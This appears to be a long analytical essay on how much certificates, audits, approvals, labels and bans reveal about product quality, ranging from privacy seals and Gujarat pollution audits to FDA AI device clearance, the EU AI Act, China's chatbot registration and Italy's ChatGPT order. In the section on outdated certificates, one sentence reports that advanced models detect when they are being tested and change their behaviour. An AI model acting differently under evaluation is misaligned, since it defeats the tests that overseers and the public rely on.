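Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weak worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, while a strong worker would spend only 0.75, so only strong workers get the diploma. It identifies them even though it taught them nothing. If the employer requires less than 1 unit, everybody gets the diploma, and if the employer requires more than 2, nobody does. In either case, it can't be used to tell strong workers from weak ones.

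A certificate separates good products from bad ones only if getting it costs the makers of bad products more than it is worth to them, and costs the makers of good ones less. A flat fee usually can't do this. An honest shop and a dishonest one pay the same $8,000 for a seal, and the dishonest shop may earn more from each customer it brings in. Real checks can do it, because a careful AI company already has the test results it needs, while a careless one would have to fake them or fix its product.

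More paperwork doesn't necessarily make an approval more informative. In Spence's model, requiring 1.9 units of education sorts workers no better than requiring 1.1, and only makes the more productive workers spend more. Autor (2016) concludes in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* that a free market can produce too much information, because the information may cost more than it is worth to society. Likewise, a 2,000-page approval file is expensive, but it doesn't distinguish better companies from worse ones if any company can buy one from a consultant.

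### Why a certifier may stop at "pass"

Certifiers also have interests of their own. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) shows that a certifier with no competitors can often profit most by revealing only whether quality meets a minimal standard, even though it knows much more.

For example, suppose products are worth anywhere from $0 to $100 to a buyer, spread evenly, and only the certifier can find out what each one is worth. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is $25. The sellers with the better half of the products pay it, buyers assume the other products are worth $25 on average, and the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller in the market.

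If the certifier instead gives the same seal to everyone who pays, buyers assume the worst about any product without it. No seller can afford to be the exception, so all of them pay a fee of nearly $50. Buyers learn nothing from the seal and pay $50, the average value, for everything. The certifier earns almost four times as much by keeping quiet. (If some products are worse than useless, it has a reason to screen those out, which is where the minimal standard comes from.)

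Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know. But competition may not help if the sellers choose the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that pass/fail certificates are then likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard. Even a weak certifier is probably better than none. In the model in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), sellers make better products with a certifier than without one, though not as good as they would if buyers knew everything.

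However, a bare pass doesn't always mean a seller has something to hide. Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue in *Coarse Grades* that the public can learn more from pass/fail grades than from exact ones, because more firms will apply for certification. In the example above, suppose that certification costs each seller $40 in staff time. With exact scores, only the top fifth of sellers find it worthwhile to apply, and buyers can't tell the rest apart. With a pass mark of 50, the whole better half applies. Buyers' guesses about a product's value are then off by $12.50 on average, compared with $16 under exact scores. Exact grades work best when they are compulsory. The US government's EnergyGuide label, which gives exact energy use, is compulsory for large appliances, while its Energy Star label is a voluntary pass.

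### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

Adverse selection occurs when the applicants who most want a certificate are worse than average. It is a familiar problem for insurers, since bad drivers want more cover. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found it among websites with privacy seals.

In the 2000s, companies such as eBay and Microsoft displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified websites' privacy practices for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman compared about half a million of the most popular sites to find out how the certified ones behaved. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems gave each sign-up form its own email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed every program the sites offered to check for spyware.

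By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The seal therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 in favour of risk, close to that of a ban by the cautious regulator. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman controlled for popularity, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

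TRUSTe relied largely on what sites said about themselves and on complaints from users. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after complaints. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had broken its own privacy policy by selling the personal details of 7.2 million users.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. But the 12% failure rate is not good evidence that the seal works. If all of those applicants were untrustworthy, then about 17% of all applicants must have been, counting the untrustworthy sites that TRUSTe certified. That is nearly seven times the rate among other sites. If some of them were trustworthy, TRUSTe was turning away good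 sites.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe were measuring different things. A site could flood its users with email and still keep the promises in its privacy policy, so TRUSTe might have applied its own standard correctly. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users take a seal as a general sign of decent behaviour, so this comparison is the one that matters to them. People make the same inference when they take an AI product's security certificate as a sign that its answers are reliable.

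The Better Business Bureau (BBB) seal, which had stricter entry rules, did better. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, when about seven would be expected by chance, but those numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. When Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, he estimated that the BBB's sites were worse than uncertified ones, by a wider margin than TRUSTe's, though the result wasn't statistically significant. The stricter seal may have been mildly informative, but his data aren't enough to tell.

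The BBB's checks were slow, applications piled up, and it eventually closed the scheme to new applicants. TRUSTe carried on, but its membership got worse. Judging by how the sites behaved later, about 2% of those it certified in January 1999 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman attributes this to users learning slowly, so worse sites can benefit for years from the reputation that respectable early members gave the seal.

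### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Websites chose whether to apply for a seal, so Edelman could only compare those that had one with those that didn't. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report an experiment on certifiers in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Many plants paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

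The researchers randomly put half of the 473 plants that had to have such an audit in two industrial regions under a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate agency repeated the measurements at a fifth of the plants on unannounced visits. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

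Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, and 73% of their readings fell in a narrow band just below it. When the agency repeated the measurements, 59% of plants were over the limit. Even if every plant that failed its audit was over the limit, at least 56% of those that passed were too. Learning that a plant had passed therefore lowered the probability that it was over the limit only from 59% to 56% at most.

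The new system reduced false passes by about 80% across all pollutants. The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites. That makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which it could now identify.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't chosen them, so incompetence doesn't explain the false passes. Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, better pay and surprise visits together, so they can't separate the effects of each. They also caution that the results may not hold in other industries. Still, this is the strongest evidence that who appoints the checker affects whether a certificate is accurate.

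### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades are the usual example of a grade that worked. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and two months later the county began giving restaurants a grade card to display in the window. Inspectors had been scoring the same kitchens for years, but customers had never seen the scores.

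In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared inspections, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the introduction of hygiene grade cards for restaurants. They found that the cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B.

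Jin and Leslie cited a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness as evidence that restaurants' higher scores didn't simply reflect more lenient inspections. Inspectors may have become more lenient because a bad grade would now hurt a restaurant's business, but leniency could not have reduced admissions.

The data don't support the famous finding that restaurant hygiene cards reduced illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards were introduced, and admissions were falling from that peak anyway. The original method also found the same "effect" in other southern counties, which had not changed their restaurant grading. The effect of the cards on illness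 disappeared once the analysis accounted for the outbreak and a gap in the original statistical model.

Ho and colleagues had believed the original hospital finding, and re-examined it while designing a grading scheme for Seattle. By then nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grades, and someone had cited the finding in 61% of the debates they traced. They did not re-examine the other two findings, so it may well be true that customers prefer an A and that scores rose. But without the hospital data, nobody can rule out that scores rose because inspectors became more lenient. Ho had also found earlier that New York's inspectors differed so much from one another that the city's grades were unreliable. The claim that disclosure worked now means only that people used the grades, which doesn't show that the grades were accurate.

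### AI medical devices

Among AI approvals, those for medical devices come closest to having a track record. The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI medical devices, 78% of them for radiology. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, which requires "substantial equivalence" to an older device.

To show equivalence, the manufacturer must show that the new device has the same use as the old one and performs about as well. For software that reads scans, it can often rely on stored images. It doesn't have to try the device on new patients or show that patients do better when a doctor uses it. If nobody tested the older device properly, the new one inherits that gap in evidence. Suppose each new program could miss one more brain bleed in a hundred than its predecessor and still count as equivalent. After ten generations, the program could miss ten more in a hundred than the original, even if no reviewer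 made a mistake.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%, in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of those events. Of all the events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

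Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of devices with it, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.7. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Their devices may also be recalled more because they are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

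The link to clinical evidence looks weaker in later work. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But recalls were much more common for devices that combine software with hardware (12.1%) than for software alone (2.1%), and such differences may explain some of the gap. After adjusting for them, the researchers estimated that a typical device's chance of recall in its first year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely. The two studies cover largely the same devices, so their findings aren't independent.

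In the raw figures, 57% of the recalled devices lacked a clinical study, compared with 29% of the others, so a missing study has a likelihood ratio of about 2 for a later recall. That is modest evidence, but clearance can't distinguish between these devices, because they all have it. A patient or hospital would do better to look up the FDA's summary of the evidence than to rely on "FDA-cleared" alone.

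A device with few recalls can still perform poorly, because manufacturers recall a device only after somebody notices a problem, and a radiologist may never find out about a tumour that both she and the software missed. Neither study can show what FDA clearance adds, because, as with drugs, nobody sees how the refused devices would have performed.

### Security authorisation for government software

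The US government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies share security reviews of cloud services instead of each doing their own. AI companies need its authorization to sell chatbots to agencies over the internet. An outside firm normally assesses the supplier's security, FedRAMP's reviewers go through the resulting file, and an agency official accepts the remaining risk. The supplier chooses and pays the outside firm, as the plants in Gujarat did.

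The best-known case of approval despite reviewers' doubts is GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for agencies and contractors that handle sensitive information. In 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported on an internal government review of the service. The reviewers had spent years asking how it protected data, and by late 2024 they still lacked the documents to judge its overall security with any confidence. FedRAMP authorised it anyway. Agencies had been allowed to use the service during the review, and by then it was in use across the government.

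Unlike in a bribed audit, the reviewers honestly recorded their views. But someone who sees only the word "authorised" can't tell this approval from one where every question had a good answer. An approval granted after a product has spread is weak evidence of quality, because refusing it would mean removing a system that thousands of people depend on. The same could easily happen with AI assistants, which agencies are adopting much faster than reviewers can study them.

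### Self-assessment in Europe and China

The EU AI Act relies heavily on companies to assess themselves. It lists eight areas in which AI systems can be high-risk, including hiring, education and policing. In seven of them, the provider checks its own system against the rules and signs a declaration. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes face recognition, the provider may need an outside body to check the system, but can usually avoid this by following official European standards. AI inside products such as lifts or medical devices goes through the checks that already apply to those products. A provider may also decide that a system used in a listed area isn't high-risk, as long as it records why and registers the system.

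Self-assessment has some value because a false declaration can be expensive. In Spence's terms, the fine makes the certificate cost a bad company more than a good one. But the fine has to be likely enough to deter cheating. Suppose a false declaration saves a company €500,000 and risks a fine of €15 million, which the Act allows. Cheating pays if the chance of getting caught is below about 3%. The value of the CE mark on an AI system will therefore depend on how often national authorities inspect these systems.

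Nobody knows yet how well approvals and certificates under the EU AI Act will predict quality, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2026 as their start date, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the duties apply, a company that advertises its hiring software as "AI Act compliant" is only describing its own preparations.

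China's registration of chatbots also starts with a self-assessment, but the test is much more specific. Under the national standard, the company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. Officials also test the model with their own questions before they accept the registration.

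China's registration process tests the model itself, which the EU's self-assessment and a FedRAMP review don't guarantee. A registered chatbot very probably avoids forbidden topics. But the standard deals with accuracy mainly for sensitive uses such as medical advice, so someone who wants help with a tax return learns little from the registration. The authorities also publish names but not scores, so the public can't tell a chatbot that barely passed from one that passed easily. Lizzeri's model of certification has the same result, though there the certifier withholds scores for profit, which presumably isn't the Chinese state's reason.

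### Testing frontier models before release

Under the American framework of 2 June 2026 for testing the most capable models before release, the testers work for the government, and the developer neither picks nor pays them. The framework gets this right where TRUSTe and the Gujarat audits got it wrong. The testers also test the model itself. But the public has no list showing which models did well.

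OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how little outsiders can infer from such a decision. A developer may release a model to only some users at first because testers found something worrying or haven't finished, because it is short of computing power, or because it wants to try the model on friendly customers. Readers who took the launch as a warning or as proof that the system was working were therefore guessing.

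Adverse selection is probably not a big problem here yet. Bad websites wanted the TRUSTe seal because it brought in customers, but a developer gains little publicity from a test whose result stays secret. The greater danger is that developers will not submit models they are unsure of, since the framework is voluntary. Adverse selection could become a problem if "tested by the US government" became a selling point, because the companies with the worst reputations would gain the most from the phrase.

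### Why certificates go out of date

Restaurants and factories change slowly enough that last year's inspection is still useful, but an AI company can replace the model behind a product overnight and keep the same name. For example, when Fable 5 came back after June's export controls, it had a new safety filter that the restricted version lacked. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that even a perfect test before release captures only one moment, while the ways people use a system keep changing. They want an independent certification scheme for AI, which gives them a reason to emphasize the faults of existing checks, but this point is hard to dispute.

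Approvals can quickly become less informative as systems are updated. Suppose the cautious regulator from earlier approves a system, lowering the chance that it is risky from 20% to 2%. The company then updates it ten times, and each update has a 3% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody fixes. The chance that the system is risky is now 28%, higher than before the regulator examined it. An unexamined system with the same updates would have a 41% chance of being risky, so the approval is still informative, but it now divides the odds of risk by less than 2, down from 12. Updates can also repair faults, and a company that tests every update carefully would do much better than this.

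Regulators have tried to plan for changes made after approval. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but not for changes that the provider planned and described in the original assessment. The FDA similarly lets a manufacturer of AI devices get clearance for a plan of future updates. This is sensible because it avoids a new review for every bug fix, but it makes the company responsible again for noticing a bad update.

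The test may also never have been representative. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A factory can similarly run cleanly only on inspection day, a problem Gujarat addressed with unannounced visits. The equivalent for an AI system would be checking how it behaves with ordinary users. Aviation and medicine have compulsory reporting of accidents and side effects, but the United States has no general equivalent for AI.

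Time affects bans and approvals differently. When Congress excluded DeepSeek from Pentagon systems, it included successor models, so the ban will still apply after the models it was written about are replaced. An approval usually covers one version, but people go on trusting later versions with the same name.

### What the informative schemes did differently

| Scheme | Who chose the checker | What the checker examined | Checks after a pass | Evidence that a pass meant quality |
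|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | The website | Mostly the site's own statements | Users' complaints, rarely acted on | Certified sites were worse |
| BBB privacy seal | The website | Practices and complaint record | Dispute process | Perhaps slightly better, small sample |
| Gujarat audits, old system | The plant | Emissions, or nothing | Very few | Almost none |
| Gujarat audits, new system | The researchers | Emissions | Surprise visits to a fifth of plants | False passes fell by about 80% |
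| Los Angeles grades | The county | The kitchen | Around two inspections a year | Customers responded, health effect unproven |
| FDA clearance (510(k)) | The FDA | Similarity to an older device | Recalls and fault reports | Few recalls, possibly more without clinical studies |
| FedRAMP | The supplier, then government reviewers | Security controls and documents | Regular monitoring | No study of outcomes |
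| EU self-assessment | Nobody outside the company, usually | The company's own file | Company monitoring, official spot checks | Not yet in force |
| China's registration | The company, then officials | Answers to test questions | Little of it public | Likely good on forbidden topics |
| US pre-release tests | The government | The model | Unpublished | Unpublished |

A certificate can be useful even when the applicant pays for it. The BBB charged websites nearly as much as TRUSTe did, and drug companies pay fees to the FDA. In both cases, the applicant couldn't shop around for a more forgiving reviewer at the same institution, and a reviewer who said no didn't lose the next job. The Gujarat auditors did lose work for saying no, at least until the researchers stopped letting the plants choose their auditors.

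The better schemes also had some way of finding out that a pass was wrong. Gujarat used repeat measurements, and the BBB had a file of customer complaints. TRUSTe received thousands of complaints too, but it decided for itself whether they mattered. For AI, the nearest thing to a repeat measurement is an outsider running the same tests on the same model. Anyone can do this with a downloadable model, but hardly anyone can do it with a chatbot version that has since been replaced.

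Good checking is slow and makes enemies, which may be why it is rare. The BBB had issued 631 certificates under its stricter seal before closing it to new applicants. AI companies can choose between a certificate that takes two weeks and one that takes six months, and they seem unlikely to choose the slower one unless the law or their customers insist.

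## How people react to bans, approvals and labels

People do not always respond to official decisions and certificates in proportion to how informative they are. Experiments on AI labels have mostly found that labels raise trust, but most used imaginary systems, so they can't show whether labels lead people to trust better systems more. There is less evidence on bans. In the two best-documented cases, many people either got around the ban or obtained the product.

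### Labels on imaginary systems

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and then surveyed a sample of 302 Swiss residents that matched the population by age and gender. Each respondent picked two AI systems from a list, one with high stakes, such as deciding on a loan, and one with low stakes, such as recommending music. They rated how much they would trust each one, from 0 to 100. Then they learned about a label covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and rated both systems again as if each had earned the label.

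With a certification label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. So people still trusted a certified loan system less than an uncertified music recommender. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the same people gave both ratings and could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. When asked, 81% said they would prefer an AI with a label, but this may overstate demand because the label cost them nothing.

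The interviews suggest that people trusted the label without fully understanding it. Eleven of the 12 interviewees understood "security" as intended, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way. Some interviewees pointed out that the label had no accuracy figure and worried that it could lead to "blind trust".

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of rating twice by comparing separate groups. In their first study, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with an AI system called MyJob. Half of them saw a certification label. On a seven-point scale, those who saw it rated the system's competence 0.95 points higher and their intention to use such systems 1.1 points higher.

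A second study, with 232 people, repeated the first and added a more detailed label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The simple label raised intention to use by 2.2 points, twice as much as in the first study, although the scenario and procedure were the same. The detailed label raised it slightly more. Both samples came from social media and personal contacts, mostly in Germany, so the size of the effect probably depends a lot on who answered.

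The third study is the most reliable because it used 846 people chosen to resemble the British population. The label raised intention to use the system by about 0.6 points and belief in its competence by about 0.8. These increases equal roughly 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, a little more than in the Swiss survey. The effect was about the same for job applications and music recommendations. If people were using the label as evidence, we might expect them to examine it more closely when a job was at stake, but there was no sign that they did.

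The British study also found that participants who had seen a certified system rated a second, uncertified system about 0.3 points lower, both on competence and on intention to use it, than participants who had seen no certified system. Participants were told explicitly that the second system "has not received a certification label". Companies rarely disclose this, so the effect may be weaker in real life.

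Whether this is a good result depends on which systems get the label. Suppose half of all AI systems deserve a trust rating of 70 out of 100 and half deserve 30, but people can't tell them apart and rate them all 50, so every rating is off by 20 points. Suppose also that a label adds 9 points, as it did for the high-stakes systems in Switzerland, and that the lack of one takes away 5, roughly as happened in Britain.

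If only the good systems get the label, people rate them 59 and the bad ones 45, and the average error falls to 13. If certifiers give it to a random half of the systems, the average error stays at 20. If they give it only to the bad ones, as in an extreme version of the TRUSTe seal, the error rises to 27. People surveyed would report the same gain in trust in all three cases.

Trust rose in both the Swiss study and *Beyond Black Boxes*, but neither can distinguish these cases, because both used fictional systems. De Almeida and colleagues conclude that labels communicate trustworthiness effectively, but the experiments only show that labels are effective at persuading people that a system is trustworthy.

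### Labels with several levels

A pass/fail label can only raise trust in the product that carries it, while a label with several grades can also lower trust, as a C in a restaurant window does. Pfeuffer (2025) tested this at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt in Germany, in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*. She asked 102 people (average age 27) to rate imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, each first without a label and then with one showing a low, intermediate or high level of data security and privacy.

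With each higher level, trust rose, anxiety fell, and people were willing to pay more. Text labels raised trust more than graphical ones, but people would pay more for products with graphical labels, so companies might well prefer those.

Pfeuffer (2026) repeated the test in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, with 100 people and a more realistic set-up that included product pictures and invented brands. The traffic-light label covered trustworthiness in general instead of privacy alone. The pattern was the same for trust, and it also held for people's intention to use the products. The grades didn't change people's opinion of the brand, so a bad grade on a fridge may not help regulators who want to shame the company that made it.

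In these experiments, people trusted a product more when it was labeled as better, but they had no way to check whether the label was right.

In both studies, people rated products without a label about the same as products with an intermediate one. Pfeuffer treats this as a bias, since people had no information about the unlabeled products. I think it is a fairly reasonable guess if hardly any products have labels, because the typical unlabeled product is then about average. It becomes a mistake once labels are common and voluntary, because the makers of good products will have applied for them and the products left without one will tend to be worse.

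### Systems that really differed

Two experiments did vary how good the AI was. In the first, *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people each made 30 decisions across three tasks: judging whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 10 pence for each correct answer.

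The researchers varied whether three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. One group of participants saw only the systems' names. Another saw an accuracy score for each system, which was useful but imperfect because about a third of the bad systems had high scores and a hidden flaw in their training data. A third, smaller group saw both the accuracy scores and the quality of the training data, in a market where nine of the ten systems were bad.

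People who saw only names picked bad systems about as often as they would have by chance. They used AI less when more of the systems were bad, but they didn't cut back nearly enough. Even after 30 rounds with feedback, they had learned very little. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

The accuracy scores made people much better at choosing. When three of the ten systems were bad, choosing at random gave a 30% chance of a bad one. Choosing among the eight with high scores, only one of which was bad, cut this to 12.5%, and participants came close to that. With the scores, they earned significantly more when three or six systems were bad. When nine were bad, the scores hardly helped, because three of the four systems with high scores were bad.

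The scores steered people towards better systems but didn't change how often they used AI. Certification labels had nearly the opposite effect in the surveys. A likely reason is that the surveys asked about a single system, so people could respond to the label only by trusting that system more or less, while people in this experiment could use the scores to compare systems.

Even with full information, people undertrusted AI a good deal. The third group could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they handed over only 58% of their decisions to it and earned about 20% less than if they had handed over all of them. Perhaps they disliked the risk or preferred to make their own mistakes.

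The other experiment tested what happens when a certified system performs badly. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of the research, describes an online study in which 644 people used an AI system to spot bacterial infestation. Before using it, people trusted a certified system about 11% more than an uncertified one and said they would be about 5% less vigilant with it. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect.

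People sometimes cite this kind of result to warn that certifying a system that later fails does more harm than not certifying it, and there is limited evidence for that. When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, and people who were more disappointed trusted it less. This indirect effect through disappointment doesn't mean that people ended up trusting the certified system much less than the uncertified one after both failed.

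People also followed correct advice from the unreliable systems more often when those systems were certified. OwnYourAI presents this as a benefit, but someone who accepts all advice will accept the correct advice too, so it isn't clear that the certificate made anyone more discerning.

Experience quickly overrode the certificate, which is encouraging. But these users could notice the errors, unlike the people in the skin-lesion study, whose trust never became more accurate. A certificate therefore probably matters longest in fields such as medicine or hiring, where people can least check it.

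### Why some studies find no effect

Labels do not always raise trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect, though trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to go looking for a positive result afterwards. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had formally verified the AI system, the type they understood least.

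Who issued the label might explain much of the disagreement. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a foundation specialising in AI had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. That is a very reassuring description, and a real app would probably say much less about its label. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* similarly found that, among 180 people who considered applying to a company that interviews candidates with AI, how fair they thought the procedure was depended heavily on how much they trusted the label.

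Another explanation is the "trust tipping point", which *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes as a threshold of trustworthiness. A label can increase trust in a system below the threshold, but adds nothing above it because people are already convinced. Fischer and colleagues describe a slightly different version, in which labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect at both extremes. The Swiss survey fits the first version, since the label increased trust more for the distrusted high-stakes systems than for the music recommender, but the British survey found no such difference. The explanation based on the issuer has better support so far.

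| Study | People | Did the AI systems differ in quality? | What happened to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski et al. | 302 | No, imaginary | Rose 7 to 9 points out of 100 |
| de Almeida and colleagues | 128, 232 and 846 | No, imaginary | Rose, and fell for systems without the label |
| Pfeuffer, data security and privacy | 102 | Only according to the label | Followed the level on the label |
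| Pfeuffer, general trustworthiness | 100 | Only according to the label | Followed the level on the label |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | Not given in the summary | Not stated in the summary | No general effect, rose if people trusted the issuer |
| Erlei and colleagues | 330 | Yes, simulated | People chose better systems but used AI no more often |
| OwnYourAI | 644 | Yes | Rose before use, then followed reliability |

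### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Researchers cannot randomly assign bans, so the evidence comes from observing how people responded to real ones. Italy's 2023 order is the best case to study because it was sudden, applied to one country and lasted only about four weeks.

On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and that nothing stopped young children from using ChatGPT. It also cited a recent data leak and ChatGPT's factual errors about people. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. It restored access on 28 April, after explaining its use of data more fully, letting people object to it and adding an age check.

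*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Google searches and traffic data showed that more Italians were using tools that disguise a user's location, which would have let them reach ChatGPT despite the ban.

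Many existing users seem not to have taken the order as a reason to stop. Their behaviour makes sense if they took it as a decision about privacy, which it mostly was. A programmer who asks ChatGPT for help with a sorting function shares little personal data. They also know from experience how good the answers are, so they would have learned nothing new from the order's complaint about wrong answers.

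However, people who use tools to disguise their location are the most attached users. Many others may have decided that the Garante had a point, or given up, and the data includes neither group. The recovery could also mean that programmers went back to how they worked before ChatGPT was released a few months earlier.

The size of the fall is doubtful as well. A later paper by the same two economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found more mixed results. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The finding that output halved therefore deserves little weight, though the rise in the use of tools for getting round the block doesn't depend on it.

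Investors seem to have seen Italy's ban on ChatGPT as the loss of something useful. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI with those less exposed. Shares in the more exposed companies did about 9% worse during the ban. That is a large gap for a four-month-old chatbot that most offices had barely adopted, so investors may have feared that Italy would go on to restrict other AI tools. But if they had believed that the Garante was protecting companies from a dangerous product, shares in the more exposed companies should not have done worse.

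### The rush to download Claude

Downloads of Claude rose after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic in February 2026, in a dispute over two limits the company put on military use. On Friday 27 February, President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, and the next day it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The analytics firm Sensor Tower told TechCrunch that US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Anthropic said that daily sign-ups broke its record every day that week.

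Publicity is the simplest explanation. Millions of people heard of Claude for the first time that weekend, and some would have tried it whatever the news was. The app had also already been climbing, from outside the top 100 at the end of January to the top 20 for most of February, after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl. Some of the record sign-ups that week came before the ban.

But publicity can't explain what happened to ChatGPT. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the Friday night, so it was in the same headlines. On the Saturday, nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app as the day before, and fewer people downloaded it. People who were merely curious would have downloaded both apps. The pattern fits political sympathy much better, with many users wanting to reward the company that had refused and punish the one that had signed.

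Third, people may have judged, correctly, that the ban had nothing to do with how well Claude worked. That would explain why the ban didn't put them off, but not why they rushed to download it, because a decision that carries no information shouldn't change anyone's behaviour.

People who fear AI surveillance could learn something from the ban, though, because Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance even though refusing hurt the company. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that Anthropic would drop those limits under pressure. If they also thought the Pentagon was half as likely to punish a company that would give in as one that would hold out, the ban should lower their estimate to 11%.

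Downloads are still a poor measure of trust. They are free, they count people who opened the app only once, and they leave out contractors who had to stop using Claude. They also can't show how the public reacted to the export controls of June 2026, because Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for everyone.

### When precautions worry people

In both cases, users had reasons to doubt that the officials were warning them about quality. Health authorities usually do warn about quality, and researchers have a longer record of how people interpret those warnings.

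In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (2005), the German risk researchers Wiedemann and Schütz tested how people react to precautions against radiation from mobile phones and phone masts. Scientists hadn't shown that the radiation harms health but couldn't rule it out, and politicians hoped that precautions would calm people. The researchers gave people information about the possible risk and told some of them that the authorities were taking precautions. Those who read about the precautions tended to be more worried, and some had less trust in how the authorities protected public health.

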